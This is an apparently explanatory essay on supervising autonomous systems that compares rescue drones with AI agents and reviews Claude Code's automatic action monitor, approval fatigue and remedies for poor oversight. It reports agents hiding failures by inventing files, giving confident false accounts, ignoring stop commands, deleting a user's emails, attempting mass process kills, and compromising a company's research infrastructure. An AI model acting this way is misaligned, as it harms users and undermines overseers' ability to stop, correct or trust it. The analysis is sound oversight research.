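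Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every command and file change. This was cautious, but users couldn't start a large task and walk away, so many reduced the number of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

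Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used a separate AI program to check the agent's actions and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. After a block, the agent usually tries another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for approval. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, reports that its similar mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

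Between interruptions, the user can follow a running list of the agent's actions and its written reasoning, or do something else. When the agent finishes, the user typically gets a summary and can inspect the changed lines of code.

### How this differs from watching a drone

A drone scanning a gully does much the same thing for several minutes, and a rescuer can see its position on a map. An agent may do hundreds of different things in that time. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, half of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds. But by early January the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes three months earlier. At one action every ten seconds, 45 minutes is enough time for 270 actions. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* left an agent working from 10pm to 5am, long enough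 for about 2,500 actions at that pace.

A falling drone might injure someone below, but a software agent can also do more damage with one action because a single command can affect thousands of programs at once. In one session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes in about 2,000 software units and queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automatic check blocked the commands. The finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible is therefore limited reassurance, because it counts a mass deletion and a single email equally.

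Unlike a drone in flight, an agent can wait while its user reads the record of its actions, but that record is long, so users tend to rely on the agent's own account. An agent can make mistakes, as drone software does when it wrongly marks a gully as searched, but it can also give a fluent and mistaken explanation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer who thought agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time and sounded very confident. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or substituting sources they had not been asked to use. A busy supervisor who reads only the agent's summary would miss such failures.

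### What people approve

Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and suggested that many users click through them by reflex. The approval rate alone does not show this, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous requests would approve 99.9% of all requests.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one is an easy way to ask for changes.

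An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. They worked on programming tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Each tester faced only one unexpected failure, and there were so many testers that the margin of error is only about two percentage points. The agent had also stopped and shown the dangerous command on the screen. A rescuer whose tablet is in a rucksack would have less help noticing a fault.

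The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, which fatigue or habit could explain. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Randomizing when the dangerous commands appeared would have helped to separate these explanations, but Anthropic does not report whether it did so.

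Real users might do better because their own code is at risk, or worse because they have deadlines and have seen thousands of harmless requests. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with its automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. Even so, real users would have to catch harmful requests at several times the measured rate before approval requests became a dependable safeguard.

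### More freedom and more interruptions

In Anthropic's February analysis of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

One explanation is automation complacency. Anthropic prefers another, that experienced users switch from approving every step to watching for moments when they need to intervene, without supervising any less.

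The logs fit both explanations because they do not show how often an interruption was needed. Suppose an agent goes wrong in ten of every 100 stretches of work for a new user, who interrupts five of those ten. If it also goes wrong in ten for an experienced user, who interrupts nine, the share of problems caught has risen from 50% to 90%. But experienced users may attempt harder tasks. If the agent goes wrong in 30 of their stretches and they still interrupt nine, they catch only 30% of the problems, so oversight has got worse even though the interruption rate has nearly doubled.

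Users interrupt agents for many reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic used an AI model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

The comparison also mixes the effects of experience with differences between people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted agents more from the start. Some of the rise in automatic approval could also come from people changing a setting, since new users started with approval requests switched on.

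Evidence from a wider range of agents fits Anthropic's reading less well. When customers built their own agents on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may be least involved where mistakes are hardest to spot.

The agent's own questions make up for some of this. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and did so more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, the most common reason (35% of cases) was to offer a choice between approaches. A busy supervisor can answer a question like this without having watched the work. But an agent cannot ask about a mistake it has not detected, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments.

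### How experienced developers check

Interviews can show whether people who let agents run are watching them. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 used them daily.

Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions, agreed on a plan with the agent and divided large tasks into small ones. Once it was running, they rarely watched. Most never made a point of looking at its reasoning, and some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer had found that corrections didn't work once an agent had gone off track, and so would stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

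The people supervising the agent did most of their checking after it had finished. This was harder than reviewing their own work, because they had not written the code and there was a lot of it. Each time the agent fixed something, it might also have changed something else, so they felt they had to read everything again.

Developers used shortcuts to save time. One was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Reading a plan is much faster than reading the code, but the plan does not change if the agent departs from it. Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although tests catch only the kinds of fault they cover, and the agent may have written the tests as well as the code. They also skimmed the code, the summary or the agent's reasoning for anything odd.

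The riskiest shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know well. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after deciding that every line "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. These developers relied on the agent most when they were least able to judge its work. A mountain guide dealing with a drone's software would nearly always be in that position.

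Some developers checked agents' work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would depend on. This is a reasonable use of limited attention, as long as the demonstrations do not later become part of a real product.

These interviews count against the idea that people who stop approving each step start watching closely. They do not refute it, because the developers gave agents fairly small tasks and were interviewed before the period that Anthropic studied. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Still, the interviews suggest a third explanation for rising automatic approval, that developers move their oversight to the beginning and end of a task.

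Letting an agent run commands without approval is sensible when the work can wait for review. If people refuse only about one dangerous command in seven, a programmer loses little by no longer approving each command, and can choose a quiet hour to check the result. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. But when an agent sends emails or deletes files, any damage is done before its user starts to check, so letting it run without approval would be complacent even if the user reviewed the results carefully.

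### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's claim that oversight degrades the overseer is more pessimistic. The argument in their August 2026 position paper has several steps, and the evidence they cite is much stronger for some than for others:

| Step in the argument | Evidence about agents | Evidence by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests make users approve without thinking | Companies' descriptions and users' own accounts | Research on automation bias and complacency |
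| Users take shortcuts when checking | Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews | Studies of people who trusted chatbots' answers |
| Long use weakens skills and critical thinking | No measurements of the same overseers over time | Studies of other AI tools and automation, including brain activity during essay writing |
| Users lose track of the situation and cannot step in well | Users' own accounts | Decades of research on automated systems |
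| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Research showing that agents can hide failures, but not that careless approvals taught them to | Research on chatbots that flatter their users |

The evidence about agents shows that people often oversee them poorly. The claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at it depends mainly on the third step, which is supported by analogy rather than direct evidence. The interviews do not provide that evidence, although Mitchell and colleagues cite them several times and Passi worked on both papers. Developers who take shortcuts may have lost the habit of careful review, or they may always have worked that way.

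Anthropic's experiment adds a measurement to the first step, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But that decline happened within one session and might reverse after a night's sleep, so it doesn't show that months of supervision weaken people's judgment. To test that, researchers would have to plant errors in agents' work and compare how many the same people catch at the start and after several months. They would also need a comparison group that kept doing the work by hand. The colonoscopy studies conflict, which is a reason not to assume the result.

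The last step is a feedback loop. A tired user approves a confidently worded summary without checking it, and the company counts the approval as a success. Training then favours summaries that are easy to approve, which makes the next user less likely to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it, but only if companies trained agents on approvals without independently checking whether the work was good. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed.

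They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This reply is convincing for an agent with access to a bank account, but weaker for one that prepares a code change and leaves it for review, because the user is again judging a result.

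Another objection is that agents will need less oversight as their behaviour comes closer to what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has yet demonstrated such progress, and that training agents on users' preferences is a poor way to achieve it if users prefer fluent and agreeable answers. This is a good reason to keep overseers for now, but it does not show that the overseers' abilities are declining.

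### Agents that their users could not stop

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars, deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The agent had performed well for weeks on a less important test inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

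*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a post in which Yue wrote of an OpenClaw agent, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the computer to stop it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) also records repeated failed attempts to stop the agent remotely, as well as hundreds of deletions. The AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete the emails.

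The likely cause, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, was the size of the inbox. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the agent's software compresses earlier material. The instruction to wait may have been lost that way. Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, though she thought she might have missed one.

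Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do, but could not stop the agent in time because it did not respond to commands from her phone. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the operator had a working brake but was not looking at the road. Yue was also lucky to notice so soon. If the agent had deleted 200 emails at one a second, someone who checked every 15 minutes would have had only a 22% chance of seeing it happen.

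Yue's weeks of testing gave her good reason to trust the agent with a small inbox, but the probable fault appeared only when the agent had much more to read. She called this a "rookie mistake". A rescue service could make the same mistake if it tested a drone on short flights and then relied on it for an all-day search.

In a more serious case, people found out only after the agents had acted. *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes how the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a computing service used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused, for two weeks, one form of training on the models it was preparing for release.

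OpenAI could stop its agents because it controlled the service they ran on, whereas Yue could not stop hers from her phone. But stopping them interrupted legitimate research, and teams had to reorganise their work around the new restrictions. A lone rescuer or office worker may lack both the access to shut down a shared system and the authority to disrupt everyone else's work.

### How often people are still needed

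Leaving an agent alone makes most sense if it seldom needs help, but agents often need help with hard work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, estimates that in October agents needed no help to complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The remaining tasks either needed a person or did not succeed.

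Working on several tasks at once makes an interruption still more likely. If a researcher gives three such tasks to agents and each has an independent 46% chance of success, all three will finish unaided only about 10% of the time (0.46³). This scenario is realistic at OpenAI, where by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 working days of ag time for every working day of a person's time. Even among successful tasks, over half of those that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

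The average covers large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on AI training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for running AI models. Someone who knows this can leave an agent alone to watch a training run but supervise it closely on the programming task. Similarly, a rescuer could let a drone scan open ground alone but plan to be free to supervise it when it enters a wooded gully.

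As success rates rise, agents will need help with a smaller share of tasks, but their mistakes will be harder to find. Suppose agents admit to four out of five failures and report the rest as finished. At a 46% success rate, 100 tasks would produce 54 failures, about 11 of them reported as finished. Roughly 19% of the work reported as finished would be wrong, so checking all of it would clearly be worthwhile. At a 90% success rate, only two of the 92 tasks reported as finished would be wrong, and a busy person might reasonably stop checking.

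But people are likely to give more work to better agents. With ten times as many tasks, the 90% success rate would leave 20 wrong results among 920 reported as finished. There would be nearly twice as many hidden failures as before, spread among 16 times as many results. People may also hand over harder tasks, which would keep the success rate down. Inside Anthropic, improvements in the agent have so far outweighed that effect. Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

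Better agents would also give supervisors less practice, as in Bainbridge's final irony. A researcher who hands over three tasks a day to an agent with a 46% success rate has to deal with a failure or a request for help on most days. At 99%, this would happen about once every 33 working days. The researcher would still get far more practice than a rescue volunteer, but would have less reason to be watching when the agent failed or asked for help.

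## Remedies that have been tried and what they achieved

A busy supervisor needs help that takes little attention, but researchers have tested most remedies on people with attention to spare. Good results therefore often show how a remedy helps a full-time operator, and it remains uncertain how much it would help a rescuer on a slope.

### Choosing what to tell the rescuer

SHERPA's engineers tried to protect the rescuer's attention by filtering messages. *Attentional multimodal interface for multidrone search in the Alps* (Cacace, Caccavale and colleagues, 2016) describes an interface that selects which alerts, warnings, routine reports and changes in a drone's state reach the rescuer. It can deliver them as sound in the headset, pictures on the tablet or vibration from a wearable band. The choice depends on what the rescuer and the drones are doing, how much the rescuer can take in through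 each channel, and the constraints on switching between tasks. A climber using both hands might feel a vibration when a drone's battery runs low, and find the routine reports on the tablet later.

The engineers initially assessed this interface in simulation but did not switch it on during their flight at the Pordoi Pass. It has therefore not been tested with a rescuer who was climbing.

The filter would take almost none of the rescuer's attention while it worked. But a rescuer who hears nothing cannot tell whether the drones are fine, the filter has held back a warning or the software has crashed. Bainbridge warned that a display ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop. She also pointed out that nobody knew how much it would confuse operators if displays changed without their control.

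The filter must also estimate how long each fault can wait. A dead camera can wait half an hour if enough daylight remains to search the gully again, but a drone drifting towards a rock face needs attention immediately. The filter can only pass on faults that another part of the system has detected. To make faults easier to detect, Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse. A drone that stopped searching when its camera died would be easier to supervise than one that kept flying over the gully.

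### Advice on what to do next

An operator with several drones may see every alert and still not know which to deal with first. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built software that recommends an action. They had too few recordings of people running simulated searches to train it on those alone, so they varied the decisions in each recording and simulated the consequences, which produced about 1,000 artificial searches that resembled the recorded ones. The software used these to predict how much an action would help by the end of a mission. At regular intervals, and whenever a drone raises an alert, it ranks the possible actions and shows the operator the top three.

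In the test, six simulated drones searched a town for 20 minutes. Image software flagged possible targets, and the operator had to confirm them. Each operator completed two missions with advice and two without, and half had the advice first. With advice, operators found 20% more targets and the drones scanned 26% more of the area. Operators rated their workload about the same, at 57.5 out of 100 with advice and 58.9 without.

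Much of the benefit may have come from changes that operators rarely made on their own, such as adjusting a drone's height, its speed, or the confidence threshold at which the image software raised an alert. Operators made such changes 2.25 times per mission without advice and 6.75 times with it.

The evidence that advice helped people find more targets is weaker than the evidence that it helped them scan more area. Barr and colleagues report a probability of 0.04 that chance alone would produce such a gain in targets, but they used a one-sided test, which does not allow for the possibility that advice makes people worse. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.08 for targets, but still only about 0.004 for area.

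These operators had no other job, and the drones alone produced a workload rating of nearly 60. Advice that leaves this workload unchanged does not free a rescuer to climb while supervising drones. In an early version, the advice appeared in a separate tab from the drones' alerts, and operators felt so pressed to answer the alerts that they often missed the advice. A later version put both in one list, in different colours. This works for someone looking at the list, but a rescuer whose tablet is in a rucksack would miss both.

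The software did have one feature that would suit a rescuer well. It checked for drones that had stopped making progress without raising an alarm, a fault that someone glancing at a map can easily miss.

Advice also has a long-term drawback. Bainbridge noted that people who follow advice react more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out the sequence themselves, and get no practice in thinking. A rescuer who always accepted the top recommendation would be poorly prepared for a situation new to the software. For instance, the advising software could not interpret the written intelligence that operators received during the search, so they had to decide for themselves what it meant for the drones.

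### Robots that ask for help

If a robot asks for help, its supervisor doesn't have to notice that it needs help, but it is hard to know when a request is worth the interruption. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied this problem with a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time when an obstacle blocked the direct path to an object and 97% of the time otherwise. A person watched through the robot's cameras and could take over with a joystick.

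The team scored three points when the robot succeeded alone and lost four when it failed. It scored one point if the robot asked for help, and nothing if the person took over without being asked. On a hard object, a robot left alone would therefore score an average of

(0.75 × 3) − (0.25 × 4) = 1.25 points,

slightly more than the one point for asking. But people did not always leave it alone. The researchers estimated from a first experiment that people who trusted the robot let it attempt a hard object 94% of the time, while people who distrusted it did so only 43% of the time. An attempt was thus worth about 1.18 points with a trusting supervisor and 0.54 with a distrustful one. The robot should ask for help in the second case but not in the first.

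The researchers programmed the robot never to ask about easy objects, and to ask about hard ones unless it calculated at least about a 73% chance that the person trusted it. They compared it with a robot that never asked. Among the 18 people whose results they used, the median score was 84 with the robot that asked and 69 with the one that didn't, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help with a hard task can repair trust, but the evidence is thin. They estimated that a request had a 13% chance of making a distrustful supervisor trusting, with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points. The robot's 73% threshold does not depend on this effect, because the scores above give almost exactly the same threshold when later trust is ignored.

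The scoring also favours asking. A person who took over did the same joystick work whether or not the robot had asked first, but earned a point only if it had. A request might be a much greater burden on a rescuer than this experiment assumed. If a request were worth half a point instead of one, the robot would do better in the short run never to ask, since an attempt was worth 0.54 points even with a distrustful supervisor. If a failure lost ten points instead of four, the robot should ask about every hard object. A rescue service would have to set these values before a search, and they would change when the rescuer found a casualty.

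Those supervisors watched the robot full time. In a follow-up, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), Mangalindan and Srivastava gave people a second task, keeping a mouse cursor inside a moving ball. The robot also estimated how absorbed the person was in that task. When it asked for help, it stopped and waited, so the person could finish with the ball first.

If the person was doing badly with the ball, the robot assumed that they were already watching the robot and asked them for help with hard objects. If the person was absorbed in the ball and seemed to trust the robot, it went ahead alone. The median score was 65.75 with this robot and 57 with one that never asked for help, and people interrupted it 16 times instead of 23. The comparison had only five participants, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

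It is also unclear whether fewer interruptions meant better supervision. People with the second task interrupted the robot at a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.173 in an earlier experiment without the second task. They may have made fewer unnecessary interruptions, or they may have let more failures happen. A robot designed to avoid interruptions will tend to attempt hard tasks when nobody is watching. That makes sense if the robot's estimate of its own success rate is accurate, as it was here, but it would be dangerous in a drone that overestimated its ability to fly in wind.

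A blocked path is also an easier difficulty for a robot to recognise than a dead camera.

### Limits agreed before take-off

A rescuer has more time to think before a search than during one, so it helps to make decisions early. Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström (2013), in *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation*, worked out a formal way to do this at Linköping, one of SHERPA's partner universities. They define a task as

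τ = ⟨α, φ, constraints⟩,

where α is a plan, φ is a goal and the constraints are limits on how the machine may reach it. A rescuer might ask for a scan of an area with a colour camera from a height of 30 to 50 metres, and list the places where the drone may land. With a goal, an empty plan and few constraints, the drone can choose nearly everything. A fixed sequence of actions with many constraints leaves it almost no choice.

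Before starting a task, a drone has to check, as far as it can, that it is able to finish the task within the limits. This may involve planning the flight, estimating how long it will take and asking other drones to do parts of the task. If the plan works, the drone sends a proposal for approval; otherwise it must refuse the task. Once it has accepted, it cannot give itself more freedom than the task allows unless the person who set the task agrees.

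This would prevent some failures that supervisors otherwise have to catch. A drone without enough battery to scan three gullies would report this before take-off, when the rescuer could still send a second drone or leave out a gully. The rule against taking extra freedom also addresses what went wrong with Summer Yue's email agent, provided that the software stores the limits where the agent cannot lose or rewrite them.

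A drone can also ask the human operator to make a decision, and in this framework whoever receives a request can decline it. That suits a busy rescuer, but only if the drone has a plan for when the rescuer declines or doesn't answer.

Doherty and colleagues installed a prototype on their research aircraft, which ranged from a 1.4-kilogram drone to a helicopter 3.6 metres long. According to Linköping University's *Delegation‐Based Collaboration*, the complete system ran in simulation and some parts ran in real flights. These tests checked whether the software worked but did not measure whether it helped people supervise better.

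The rescuer's main burden is thinking of the right limits. A drone told to stay above 30 metres will do so, but it may mark ground as searched without a working camera if nobody thought to forbid that. The drone can also commit to a task it is unable to do if it has inaccurate information about its own capabilities.

Each mission has one machine or person with overall responsibility, even if others carry out parts of it. This prevents a gully from going unsearched because two drones each left it to the other. It does not settle who answers to the missing person's family, because a drone assigned a task cannot be held accountable for it.

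### Stopping, hovering and going home

Setting limits on a machine also requires deciding what should happen when it is about to exceed them. Bainbridge distinguished between processes that can simply shut down and those that somebody or something must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. She recommended automatic shutdown when it is easy and cheap.

SHERPA's rover belongs to the first group. If its software cannot resolve a situation, the rover can stop on the path and wait. A drone has to keep flying, so its safe state is to hover, return to base or land. All three can be dangerous, because hovering uses up the battery, the straight route home may cross a ridge, and a drone that lands where it is may come down in a river.

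Suppose a drone with a 25-minute battery develops a fault after ten minutes and needs five minutes to fly home. It can hover for ten minutes while it waits for help. A rescuer who is free for one minute in every 20 has only about an even chance of attending to it in that time, so the drone needs a second automatic response in case no one does.

How quickly a failure develops determines who should respond. Bainbridge thought people could shut down a process by hand if it was safe to leave it for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. If it could fail within seconds, it needed a reliable automatic response, whatever that cost. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued that nobody should build the process. A drone 90 seconds from a rock face could hit it before a rescuer who checks every 15 minutes looks again, so the drone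 must be able to avoid the rock by itself.

An automatic safe state requires almost nothing of the rescuer, but it can give a false sense that the search is going well. A drone that comes home early leaves ground unsearched, and the map has to show that ground as unsearched. An oversensitive drone might also return so often that it searches very little.

People still need a way to stop a machine for reasons it cannot recognise, such as a helicopter approaching with a casualty team. Cacace and colleagues let the operator stop a drone by voice or gesture, which is much quicker than finding a tablet. Wind noise could drown out a voice command, so a physical button would be a sensible addition.

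Most software agents are more like the rover than the drone, because they can usually pause safely. But some tasks are unsafe to leave half done. An agent that stops while changing a live booking system may leave customers charged for rooms they do not have. Such an agent might need to finish or undo the current booking before it can stop safely.

A stop control also has to work when the agent ignores messages, as Yue's did, and the supervisor needs the authority to use it. If stopping causes little disruption and the machine can resume where it left off, a supervisor can stop it on a suspicion and investigate later. That would ease the double bind Dekker and Woods described, of intervening either too early or too late.

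### Keeping people in practice

Flying a drone out of trouble takes more skill than stopping it. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. She wrote that if this was "laughable" for a particular plant, the operators must have a simulator.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* reports an experiment on the first suggestion. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel for three half-hour sessions while software monitored the engine gauges, much as in Parasuraman's complacency experiments. In one group, everybody took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then handed them back to the software. This kind of temporary return to manual control improved people's later monitoring of the software.

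The result concerns attention within an hour and a half, so it doesn't show that manual control preserves skills over years. The method would also take up a lot of a rescuer's time during a search. Ten minutes of manual control took up 11% of the experiment, but a rescuer with one free minute in every 20 would need more than three hours to find ten free minutes. The method suits office workers better. A programmer who gives most tasks to an agent could do every tenth one by hand, and would have some choice about when.

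Rescuers have to practise between searches. According to Bainbridge's review, a simple simulator can teach them how a drone normally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Still pictures can teach people to recognise some faults, but not those that appear as changes over time, such as a battery that drains too quickly. Because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, she argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

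Bainbridge advised against artificially raising the rate at which a computer fails, because operators would stop trusting it. A rescue service that planted false faults during real searches to keep people alert would risk the same loss of trust. A rescuer who left a casualty to deal with a fake fault would also have good reason to be angry.

Volunteers could rotate, spending some days as the drone pilot at base and others on the slope. This would give climbers a better idea of what the drone can do, but each person would get less practice as a pilot. An hour of simulator training twice a year for all of the roughly 7,000 volunteers in the Italian service would take 14,000 hours. Training only one in 20 of them, about 350 people, for an hour every month would take 4,200 hours, and they would probably be much better pilots.

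### A second person or a named safety lead

Using specialist drone pilots makes sense only if other rescuers do the climbing, as they did on Monviso and in Kosciuszko National Park. This solves the problem of the busy supervisor because the pilots are free to supervise the drones. However, every search then needs a trained pilot, and the climbers have to spend some of their time on radio calls.

Two people can also each assume that the other is dealing with a problem. A pilot who sees a blank thermal picture may think the ground team has already searched that gully, while the team thinks the drone has. Bainbridge compared an unclear division of work between people and computers to human teams that haven't settled who is responsible for what. Adding a pilot to a drone and a climber makes this confusion more likely unless the pilot and climber agree beforehand who will declare an area searched.

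One remedy is to put a named person in charge of safety. The best recent test of this idea, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents instead of people. It gave programming tasks to single agents and to teams of a manager and eight programmers, all versions of Anthropic's Claude. In one task, the agents had to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both.

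Teams of agents wrote less safe software than single agents did. With the most capable model, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower. The programmers in a team tended to keep to their own parts of the work. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, and less likely to fix it when they found that it would miss sick patients.

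The researchers then tried several remedies. These are the average gains over an ordinary team in the share of cases caught, after allowing for differences between models:

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Equivalent out of the 28 sepsis patients in the test |
|---|---:|---:|
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 | 7 |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 | 4 |
| Safety lead and specification together | 32 | 9 |
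| A single agent instead of a team | 24 | 7 |

The safety lead had to make sure that the finished program was safe, and the lead could change any part of it. About three-quarters of the gain was associated with more testing, more discovery of harm and more attempts to fix it. The lead's effect varied between models, and it helped inconsistently on a second task, recommending news articles. Combining the lead with a written specification worked most reliably.

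Neither telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety nor having them report concerns to the manager closed the gap on the sepsis task. If the same applied to people, asking all five members of a rescue team to monitor the drones would be a poor substitute for assigning one member to do it.

People might show a similar effect, since psychologists first described diffusion of responsibility in human bystanders. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested no humans, and an AI safety lead has several advantages over a human one. It can read the whole program and test it in the same working session. It does not get tired or worry about annoying a colleague, and the software lets it rewrite anyone's work. A human lead may have to argue with a more senior person while also doing another job. If the rescue service gave the title to the rescuer on the slope, it would name somebody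 to blame without creating more time for oversight.

Caution also has a downside that the safety scores don't measure. The two goals conflicted by design, so catching more sepsis cases meant treating more patients and spending more money. A human safety lead could similarly prevent every drone accident by grounding the drones, but this would leave the missing person undiscovered.

The findings apply more directly to someone who supervises a team of AI agents. That person could make one agent the safety lead and give it a written specification, which would take little of their attention. They would then depend on the lead to detect problems in the other agents' work, and would still need a way to check whether it did.

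### Who checks the monitor

Automated monitors include agents that check other agents, the program that now approves or blocks Claude Code's actions, and simple battery alarms on drones. They don't get bored, and one that can block an action works even if the supervisor is asleep. Automated monitors save a busy person more attention than any other remedy except a second human.

Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm fails, and her question applies to every such monitor. She accepted that urgent and unlikely events might need "alarms on alarms", but even then nobody watches the last alarm in the chain.

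A second monitor is most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose each of two monitors misses 5% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one fault in 400. If both rely on the same frozen video picture, they may miss the same faults, and the pair will then miss one in 20, just as a single monitor would. Two AI monitors built on the same model could also share blind spots.

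Automated monitors of AI agents have known gaps, so a quiet monitor is not proof that an agent is behaving well.

Checking a monitor is nevertheless easier to fit into a busy day than watching a machine, because a person can choose when to test an alarm but not when a fault will occur. Before take-off, a rescuer could hold a hand in front of the thermal camera to make sure that the software registers it, then cover the lens to make sure that the alarm sounds. This takes a minute, but it only shows that the alarm worked at the start of the search, so the drone would have to repeat some version of the test in flight. In an office, a colleague could regularly test the monitor with harmless examples of actions that it should block.

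### Which parts of oversight each remedy supports

The remedies help with different parts of oversight, and several help only under conditions that a busy supervisor may not meet:

| Remedy | Noticing | Understanding | Deciding | Acting in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered alerts | Yes, for faults that software detects | Little | No | Only if the person is free |
| Advising software | Some faults, such as a stuck drone | Little | Yes | Helps to put urgent tasks first |
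| Requests for help | Yes, for difficulties the machine recognises | Partly, if the request explains the problem | No | Only if the machine can wait |
| Limits set in advance | No | No | Yes, before the task | Yes, if software enforces them |
| Automatic safe state | No | No | Yes, before the task | Yes, for faults that software detects |
| Stop control | No | No | No | Yes, if it is within reach and works |
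| Practice | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the person is free |
| Second person at base | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with authority and controls |
| Named safety lead | Yes, in AI teams | Probably, in AI teams | Yes, in AI teams | Yes, in AI teams |
| Automated monitor | Yes, for faults that it covers | Little | Only by fixed rules or its own judgment | Yes, if it can block actions |

Noticing problems and acting in time are the easiest tasks to automate, because software can watch constantly and respond within a second. People can often make decisions before the search. Understanding a problem is harder to automate or do in advance, because it depends on what has gone wrong, what the drone was doing earlier and what the rescuers know about the valley. With practice, a person can understand a problem faster, but they still need minutes to investigate it. A second person has that time, but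 then the climber no longer supervises the drones.
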